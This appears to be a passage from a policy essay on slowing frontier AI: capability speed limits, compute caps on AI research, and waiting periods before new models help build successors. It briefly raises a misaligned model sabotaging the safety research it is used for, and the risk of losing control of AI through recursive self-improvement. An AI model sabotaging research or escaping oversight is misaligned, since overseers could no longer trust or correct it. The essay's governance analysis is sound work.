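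To set a speed limit, lawmakers would first want to know how fast capability is growing now. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Measured from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a rate of 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. So 14 to 16 points a year is a reasonable estimate of the present pace.

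METR's time horizon gives a much less settled answer. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196 days for all its data since 2019, 131 days for data since 2023 and 89 days for data since 2024. A law that allowed "half the current rate of progress" would have to say which of these is the current rate:

| Start of the data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after three years at half that rate, from 16 hours |
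|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 111 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 290 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,140 hours |

The last column ranges from about three working weeks to more than half a working year. A law that limited growth to half the rate since 2024 would still allow a doubling every 178 days, which is faster than the average since 2019.

More data may not soon settle how fast AI capabilities are growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth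 rate. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by writing the permitted rate into the law as a fixed number instead of tying it to the current trend. Suppose they allow 5 ECI points a year from Astra's score of 167. The best model could then score 172 in September 2027, 177 in 2028 and 182 in 2029. At 15 points a year, the best model would reach 182 in September 2027 and 212 in 2029. If AI becomes dangerous at 197, the 5-point limit would give people six years to prepare instead of two.

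Nobody knows whether it becomes dangerous at 197. The 5 points also may not always represent the same amount of real ability, because the ECI's scale depends on the shape of curve Epoch chose and on the benchmarks available at each time. Epoch also warns that the acceleration it found is mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A limit on the ECI might hold back progress in those fields and miss faster growth in something like persuasion.

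### Telling a breach from noise

Regulators would like to check a limit of 5 points a year every quarter to catch violations early, but they would struggle because Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia, a website that republishes the index, notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points. Recent scores seem steadier, but even they can move by up to a point, and the limit works out at only 1.25 points a quarter.

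The uncertainty around each score is larger. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1 and from 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. If the errors in two such scores are independent, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. Some of the error is probably common to both models, which would make the margin smaller. With a margin of 2.1 points, a company that kept exactly to 1.25 points in a quarter could appear to have gained 3.4, and one that went at full speed and gained 3.75 could appear to have gained only 1.6.

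Over a full year, growth of 5 points can be clearly distinguished from growth of 15 with the same margin of error, but not from growth of 6 or 7. Regulators could therefore measure every quarter but punish only on the basis of a year or more of data. However, a company advancing at full speed could then be 10 points over the limit before anyone had grounds to act.

A legal limit on the time horizon would have to wait even longer. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5. If the law allowed one doubling a year, growing from the low end to the high end would take 2.7 years at the maximum legal rate.

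Recalculation can also move the starting point. If Epoch later lowers Astra's score from 167 to 166, a company that trained its model to stay just under 172 might find that the limit had become 171. The fairest solution is probably to limit how far a new model may score above a named reference model, and to score both in the same edition of the index. Companies would then have a reason to seek a high score for the reference model and a low score for the new one, so someone other than the company should measure both.

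### Jumps and overshoots

Capability rises in steps because companies release separate models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 three months later. If a limit of 5 points a year had started with o1-mini, o1 would have become legal in late November 2025. The next big step, o3, came out in April 2025 but would not have been legal until October 2026.

OpenAI could not have known o1's exact score before training it. A company in that position can stop training well short of the limit, which wastes some of its allowance, or finish the model and wait. If the limit rises 5 points a year, a company whose model is 4 points over has to wait almost ten months. Meanwhile the forbidden model is on its servers, where someone might steal it and researchers would want to use it. Epoch points out that frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster, so regulators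 can't judge the pace only by releases. Like a ceiling, the limit has to cover internal models, and a company has to block access to any model over the limit or delete it.

The law could instead let companies save up unused allowance. That would suit developers who train one large model every few years, but it would also permit a jump of 15 points after three years without gains. People who want a speed limit so that society can adapt gradually would be unhappy with that.

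A speed limit also needs a rule on whether one company's overshoot changes the limit for everyone else. If permitted growth is measured from the best existing model, a breach raises the limit for all the company's rivals, and perhaps for the company itself. A fixed line avoids this. The 0.2 target used one, and because GPT-4 was already far above it, the post described the target as effectively a moratorium on stronger models until 2029. The political drawback, according to one commenter, is that every company without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until then.

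### One limit for everyone, or one for each company

Suppose the leading company has a model that scores 167 and a rival has one that scores 160. If a limit of 5 points a year applies to the frontier, both may reach 172 after a year, so the rival may gain 12 points. If the limit applies to each company separately, the leader may reach 172 and the rival only 165.

A limit for each company preserves the leader's advantage by law, which competition authorities would be unlikely to welcome, and it has no obvious starting point for a new company with no model. It also stops laggards from catching up with the leader. Their catching up would add little new danger, though more companies with a powerful model means more chances for one of them to lose control of it. A frontier limit seems better on the whole, though it takes away much of the reward for being first. Leads are short anyway. According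 to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and no model has led for as long since. Several companies would probably reach a frontier limit within months of each other.

Catching up matters more between countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in raw capability, which is 5 to 10 ECI points at 15 points a year. If only American companies obeyed a limit of 5 points a year and Chinese companies continued at 15, the lead would disappear in six to twelve months. The group itself estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if the United States stopped completely, because much of Chinese progress comes from learning from American models and methods.

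### Perplexity as a measure of pace

OpenAI wants developers to track their pace by perplexity. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for several OpenAI models. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a newer model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the newer model gave it 47%.

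Perplexity has one big advantage as the measure for a speed limit. Developers can watch it fall during pretraining and stop the run when it reaches the permitted value, so they can avoid exceeding the limit by accident.

But a perplexity limit would have missed the most important change of recent years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and reasoning. Over most of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by about 24 points. The limit would hardly have affected OpenAI until 2026, when its pretraining suddenly improved.

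A fixed annual limit would also become less strict over time. Perplexity has an unknown minimum, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach it.

Comparing companies is also hard because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's proposal also does not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to the same article. Pachocki proposes no annual rate, only limits tied to progress in monitoring.

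### Using the rate to adjust other limits

The AI Futures Project suggests a more modest use for measurements of capability growth. If capability grew faster than intended, the government would raise the minimum shares of compute that must go to customers and safety research. Similarly, a central bank raises interest rates when average prices rise faster than it wants, rather than fining shops that raise prices too quickly.

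Commenters on the 0.2 target proposed much the same idea in 2023. They suggested limiting training compute directly and adjusting the limit according to a basket of benchmarks, which would be updated as people use AI for new things. One of them had first proposed limiting the benchmark scores, but then realised that companies could respond by moving into areas the basket didn't cover.

This arrangement suits imprecise measurements much better than a prohibition does. A company can control how it uses its chips but not exactly how capable its next model will be. A 2-point measurement error also matters less if it tightens the compute limit somewhat for six months than if it makes a model illegal. Regulators can correct the mistake at the next review.

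Suppose the government wants frontier capability to rise 5 points a year but finds that it rose 9. If capability growth is roughly proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, the government would need to slow the growth of companies' R&D compute to about five ninths of its current rate. It would have to repeat the adjustment as better evidence came in, and make a larger cut if AI was doing more of the research.

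The main weakness is delay, because it takes most of a year to measure the pace reliably and some months more for a tighter compute limit to affect new models. That may be acceptable while frontier models gain 15 points a year. If AI research speeds up so much that they gain 15 points in a quarter, the regulator will be adjusting the limit in response to models that are already several generations old, so it would also need the power to stop training immediately.

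## Caps on compute spent on AI research

A cap on training runs does not restrict most of a company's research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to final training runs, which produce released models. The rest went to synthetic data (AI-generated training data), trial runs to find out which methods work, and other research.

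The figure of about a tenth is based on thin evidence. Epoch AI derived it from press reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what the released models cost to train. It has called its figures for OpenAI's R&D compute "quite uncertain". Denain and Wu added two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public, and found shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The evidence therefore covers only three companies, with about a year of data for each.

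They also measured spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP. A training cap would still miss most of the company's computation.

### Two ways to limit research compute

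One way to cap research compute is to limit the share of a company's compute that can go to it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that each company use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers, at least 25% for published safety research, and at most 5% for making models more capable. The company could also donate the safety share to outside safety nonprofits. The 5% would have to cover experiments, training runs and any AI systems that work as researchers.

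The group would impose these shares no later than around the point at which AI fully automates software engineering, which it calls Automated Coder. If dangerous capabilities were already close, it would start with a pause (a 100% customer share) and move to the lower shares once auditors were in place.

A 70% customer share would be a big change for a frontier company. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to customers or final training runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, has a leading company using 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and only about 20% for customers. This is only a forecast, but it suggests how companies might allocate compute without restrictions.

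In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) proposes limiting the amount of research compute instead of its share. Each company would get a yearly cap on its total R&D compute, measured in FLOP and including failed runs. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each further unit of research compute more expensive, starting at a level of compute high enough to spare small companies. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole research budget into one very large model. Regulators could raise a company's R&D cap if they approved its safety case, a documented argument that the company can handle faster progress.

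Calero combines a cap with a tax to address two kinds of harm. Some risks, such as losing control of an AI, may appear suddenly past a certain point, which calls for a hard limit. He expects others, such as social disruption, to grow more smoothly, and for these a tax lets the most valuable research continue while pricing out the rest. The tax gets weaker over time, because companies will pay more for research compute as it becomes more productive.

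He does not suggest a number for the cap or a rate for the tax, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company's yearly cap is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost roughly $5 billion before tax by Denain and Wu's method for converting dollars to FLOP, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation. The first half of this compute is untaxed and costs $2.5 billion. The next quarter is taxed at 50%, and the last quarter at 200%. A company that uses its full allowance then pays $3.75 billion for the last quarter instead of $1.25 billion, so many of its less promising experiments will no longer be worth running.

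### A share or an amount

Suppose a company has a million chips and may use 5% of them for capability research, or 50,000. If it doubles its chips, a 5% share allows 100,000, while an absolute cap still allows 50,000. This matters a great deal, because the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, rely on. For a company that grows at that rate, the two rules soon have little in common:

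| Years after the rule starts | Company's chips | Research chips under a 5% share | An absolute cap of 50,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 50,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 3.3 million | 165,000 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 10.9 million | 545,000 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 35.9 million | 1.8 million | 0.14% |

If the 5% share initially cut the company's research compute sixfold, growth would undo the cut in 18 months. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Five percent of that is $2.5 billion, half of what OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024, and a dollar now buys more computation than it did then.

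Capping research at a share of a company's total compute also preserves what Cunningham and colleagues call an economic feedback loop. Better models bring in revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and some of those chips are used for research on better models. A company that wants to do more research can sign up more customers, or give its chatbot away to raise its total compute. An absolute cap breaks this loop. The company can still buy as many chips as it likes, but it must use the extra ones to serve customers or do permitted safety work.

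An absolute cap gives a company with ten million users the same research budget as one with a billion, which will seem unfair to the larger company and helps rivals catch up. Calero notes that company caps bind only the leaders. A share can be too loose, but a fixed amount can become a near-total ban within a few years if chips get much cheaper and research needs bigger experiments. Calero would let the cap rise at an adjustable rate, which seems sensible. A share could similarly shrink as the company's chip stock grew, though that would effectively make it an absolute cap.

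### What counts as research

Both designs need someone to sort a company's computing into categories. Calero counts compute as R&D if the company controls it and the results benefit R&D. He includes money spent on other companies' models through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model.

Synthetic data clearly counts under this principle, whether the company generates it on its own chips or pays another company to generate it. The AI Futures Project is stricter about purchased data and would ban companies from buying any that is AI-generated. Otherwise, an outside firm could use the company's model to generate a million worked solutions to programming problems, discard the wrong ones and sell the rest back, and the company would record the computation only as serving a customer.

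Customer logs are harder to classify because when a customer asks a model to fix a program and then reports that the fix worked, the company gets a graded example that it could train on. Under Calero's wording, the computing behind that answer might count as research, along with a large part of the company's business. The AI Futures Project's proposal avoids this by forbidding companies to train on customer data. This rule is simpler to apply, but companies learn about misuse from real conversations, so it would probably need an exception for training the filters that block misuse.

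The proposals differ on internal use outside research, such as a finance department using a model to check invoices. Calero would not count this use. Under the AI Futures shares, it would apparently have to come out of the 5%, because the department is not an outside customer and checking invoices is not safety research. Exempting it would be reasonable, but a company could then classify a lot of other work as finance.

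A company could also avoid a cap by moving research to another firm. Most AI compute probably doesn't belong to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, so other firms have ample capacity. Two AI companies could even sell each other's researchers access to their coding models and record this as external inference. Calero's rule about API spending covers such a swap because it counts the compute toward the buyer's cap. The AI Futures design would need a similar provision.

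Under an absolute cap, a company could double its allowance by splitting in two, so Calero would have to add up the compute of related companies. Splitting gains nothing if the cap is a share of the company's total compute, since 5% of each half adds up to 5% of the whole. But a research company could then raise its allowance by merging with a firm that serves a lot of customers and taking 5% of their combined compute.

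The simplest evasion is to record research as customer inference. Regulators could roughly estimate research compute by subtracting customer inference from the company's total, but the estimate will be wrong if the company misreports inference. This is another reason for Calero's cap on single training runs, because a large run is difficult to disguise as thousands of customer queries, even if smaller experiments are easy to disguise.

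### Safety research and the publication rule

Safety research often makes models more useful. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, to make AI do what people want. The technique also helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

Because of this overlap, AI Futures would require publication instead of judging intent. A company that used its safety quota for capabilities research would pay for all the computing but share the gains with its competitors, which removes most of the reason to cheat. Auditors would only have to check whether the company published the work.

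The group would introduce the rule gradually:

1. Start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.
2. Require companies to publish all results, and all code except for exemptions that auditors approve in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.
3. Let safety researchers ask for further exemptions case by case. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any capability gains still come out.
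4. Adjust the rules until they produce safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the minimum to something like 25%.

Requiring companies to publish their experiments may make the research less relevant. A company that has to publish will not want to run experiments on its newest model with its production code, so its safety team may end up studying older or simplified systems, even though the newest model most needs studying. Publication can also spread techniques for defeating safeguards. When a company publishes a capability discovery, it loses its advantage, but every other company can then use the discovery, including those in countries without a cap. The group is more willing to accept leaks of algorithmic secrets under an international agreement than when the United States acts alone.

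These spillovers could be large compared with the 5% left for capabilities. Nobody has measured them, but for its projections the group assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would. That is one fifth of the safety quota, and it doubles the effective budget for capabilities research to 10%.

It is also unclear whether companies can use so much safety compute well. A quarter of OpenAI's $50 billion would be $12.5 billion a year, two and a half times what it spent on all R&D compute in 2024. A company short of good ideas could fill the quota with large experiments that are publishable but dull.

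As an alternative, AI Futures suggests keeping the research private and having auditors check that it is about safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the company could gain by using the results in its frontier models, and the government would lower or raise the minimum accordingly. AI Futures considers this a competitive option. It would let safety teams work on the newest models, but it would require auditors to make the judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

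### How much progress depends on compute

A cap on research compute works only if researchers can't easily do without the compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company with fewer chips can largely make up for the shortage with more or better researchers. If σ is near 0, each experiment needs a certain amount of compute that researchers can't replace.

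Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to chips. They combined the two inputs in this formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

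F is research effort, K is research compute, L is the labour of researchers and γ sets the weight of compute. The first estimate for σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when K was instead measured as the number of experiments a company can afford at nearly the size of its biggest models. Those experiments had become more expensive because the models had grown faster than computing got cheaper. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

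If γ is one half, cutting research compute to one sixth while keeping the same researchers reduces research effort to 52% of its original level when σ is 2.58, and to 17% when σ is close to zero. If AI systems then multiply research labour by 100, effort rises to about 33 times its original level in the first case, despite the cut, and stays at 17% in the second. Depending on σ, the same cap could therefore stop an explosion of AI research or hardly delay it.

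The data can't show which case is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Wu and Denain later estimated that OpenAI's experiments and other research in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to later research.

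The example is also a little unfair to research caps. AI systems that do research run on chips, and both proposals count that computing as R&D. A company could not add 100 times as much AI labour without taking compute from its experiments, unless its models needed less compute to run. Companies are shifting research compute to AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

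*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates, from the original papers, how much compute each took to develop. The experiments for the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A quarter of the improvements took almost no compute to develop, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently. Half could have been developed under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips.

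Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably won't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his count of improvements leaves out failed experiments, unpublished work at the leading companies and everything after pretraining. It also gives a minor trick the same weight as the transformer. The compute used to develop new methods has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap may slow progress more in future. If the trend continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop.

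A company-wide cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, as in the tax example, would limit how many ideas a company can try and whether it can try them on big models. It would not forbid any of the improvements on Barnett's list, and it would still allow 2,000 projects a year at the projected 2028 size. Calero thinks model size is important because training models to reason would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, however many experiments researchers had run.

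An absolute cap resembles a thought experiment in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Progress keeps accelerating if software quality doubles more than once for each doubling of the total research done so far, and gradually slows if it doubles less than once. Forethought's best guess from past data is 1 to 4 doublings. Because past researchers had more chips every year, it lowers the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock, so progress could either accelerate or slow.

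The upper end of that range is high because researchers could work around a cap in several ways. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so more experiments fit under the same cap. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or switch to work that needs less compute, such as prompting. However, some past discoveries were easy only because nobody had worked with such large computers before, and a cap would prevent more discoveries of that kind.

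Cutting compute may slow research less than proportionally, because the extra resources may not have been adding much progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that useful research depends on the scarcer of two things: the resources available and the ability to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose a company has enough compute for 60 lines of experiments but can only coordinate 20 usefully. A sixfold cut in compute leaves it with enough for 10, so its progress falls by half rather than by five sixths. Trammell thinks that resources have usually been the tighter limit, but that this could change when AI researchers become plentiful.

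### What a sixfold cut would do

A simple way to compare these possibilities is a power law:

pace of progress = (research compute)^e

Pace and compute are both measured relative to their levels before the cap. If e is 1, halving the compute halves the pace, while a smaller e means a smaller effect. Under the AI Futures shares, a company that spends 60% of its compute on capability research would have 5% left for it. The assumed spillovers from safety work would raise that to an effective 10%, a sixfold cut from 60%.

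| e | Pace after a sixfold cut | Time to make one year's progress | Cut needed to halve the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 6 years | 2-fold |
| 2/3 | 30% | 3.3 years | 2.8-fold |
| 1/2 | 41% | 2.4 years | 4-fold |
| 1/3 | 55% | 1.8 years | 8-fold |
| 1/5 | 70% | 1.4 years | 32-fold |

Company budgets give a rough idea of e. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, the effect of a small change in an input equals that input's share of the cost. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) similarly finds that the effect of better research machines on the pace of progress equals their share of research spending. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is mostly compute, e is about two thirds. But if doubling all research inputs speeds up progress only 1.4-fold,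 because people duplicate each other's work, e falls to about one third.

A sixfold cut is large enough to change e, though. If compute and researchers are poor substitutes, e moves towards 1, because compute becomes a tighter bottleneck as it gets scarcer. If they are good substitutes, e gets smaller. The table also covers only the period right after the cut. It leaves out growth in the company's chips, which helps if the cap is a share of the company's compute, and better algorithms, which help under either rule because experiments then need less compute.

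Companies could narrow the range by randomly giving some research teams more compute than others and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but admit it would be expensive. They also suggest a cheaper version with AI systems in place of human researchers, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the compute or twice the staff. Until somebody does this, a regulator who wants to halve the pace of progress won't know how strict a cap to set. The company in the example would keep 30% of its compute for capability research if e is 1, but less than 2% if e is one fifth.

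## Limits on using AI to do AI research

A company under a cap on research compute can still choose who does the research. It can leave the experiments to its human staff, or use the same chips to run thousands of copies of its newest model as researchers. The second choice can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which models help develop their successors. Each round may take less time than the last, and the staff may understand less of it.

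Four kinds of rules would weaken this loop. A waiting period keeps a new model out of AI research for some weeks after its training. A minimum age keeps it out for longer, so only fairly old models can help. A capability limit excludes strong models of any age. A token cap limits how much research work AI may do. All four are milder than the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban AI from taking the place of humans in developing new AI.

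### Amodei's waiting period

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a wide range of activities. He says Anthropic has for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At the other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part or understands what is going on. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future.

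He proposes a delay as a middle ground between these extremes. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to make this law and compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delay would keep the loop from speeding out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next.

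Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on its own models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times. Since METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, 14 days is about long enough for one outside evaluation.

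Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. The postponement is longer than 14 days, but the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland's modelling suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

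A law would have to specify when the waiting period begins, because training no longer has an obvious end. If the period begins after pretraining, a company can spend all of it on further training it had already planned. If the period restarts with every update, a small repair could put a model out of use for another two months.

"Significantly greater" needs a definition too. The difference between two scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a regulator could hardly object to an update that gains only 1 point. But five such updates add up to four months of progress at the present pace. The regulator could fix this by comparing each update with the last model that completed its wait.

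Anthropic's trial exempts alignment, security and safety work, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. The exemption makes sense because the newest model most needs study, and using it only for safety gives that work a head start. But people also worry that a misaligned model might sabotage the research it works on, and the exemption means the new model is used first in safety research, where they would least want sabotage. It would be safer to let researchers test the new model immediately but have an older one write their code.

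### What a wait costs

Suppose a company trains a new model every 120 days. If nothing can proceed without the newest model, a 75-day wait lengthens each cycle to 195 days, and the company produces 38% fewer generations in a given time. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days and cuts the number of generations by 10%.

A company would normally let the previous model carry on, though. If the new model makes research 10% faster, then in 75 days without it the company falls behind by 7.5 days of work at the old speed. It can make that up in about 7 days at the new speed. In general,

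delay per generation = W × (1 − 1/s)

where W is the length of the wait and s is how fast research goes with the new model compared with the old one. With a 120-day cycle, this gives:

| Speed with the new model (old model = 1) | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait | Fewer generations with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 days | 7 days | 5% |
| 1.2 | 2.3 days | 12.5 days | 9% |
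| 1.5 | 4.7 days | 25 days | 17% |
| 2 | 7 days | 37.5 days | 24% |
| Old model useless | 14 days | 75 days | 38% |

The same wait can therefore cost a company a week or two and a half months, depending on how much the newest model adds.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

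METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its benchmark estimate is 1.9, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

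The Indian Express reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR calls its figure of 80% for AI's share a guess. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of the whole company, its models would probably be improving much more than twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate the help they get, or most of the extra work goes into things that don't limit progress.

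Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster.

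That is a fair reason to hide the methods, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's public estimate looked different from its private one. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi, that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more.

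Companies also report how much of the work AI does. By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, but this could have saved very little time if people would have done that work quickly anyway. OpenAI claims to have an automated research intern, but its agents still fail on about two thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

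Some economists and technologists doubt that using AI to do AI research will lead to runaway progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects their arguments. Ramez Naam argued in September that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. By contrast, Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at sums to solving famous problems in about three years.

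Later evidence has undercut Naam's point about acceleration. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that nothing had changed except for one jump with Claude Mythos, but METR's data on unreleased models rule this out. The argument about rising costs is still good, since a loop that needs ever more money and chips may slow down by itself.

METR's figures also give a rough idea of which row of the table applies. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has made research about 1.7 times as fast. With three generations in a year, each new model would make research about 20% faster. A 75-day wait would then delay research by about 12 days per generation, and a 14-day wait by a little over 2. So the evidence favours the case in which the previous model stays in use, though with a delay somewhat longer than the 7 days in the example. The true delay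 may well be longer by now, because 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing.

### Too short, uncheckable and self-serving

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations of Claude. If no progress happens during the waits, the trial gives humanity 84 more days. If the previous model instead continues the research during each wait, and each new model makes research 20% faster, the trial gives only 14 more days. Extending each of the six waits to 75 days would raise that to 75 days.

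Lifland is less critical of the 14-day wait, which he considers non-negligible and good practice for something longer. In the AI Futures Project's model, it would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these are medians of wide distributions, and the longer wait's figures rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland still thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would prefer to pause AI R&D as soon as possible.

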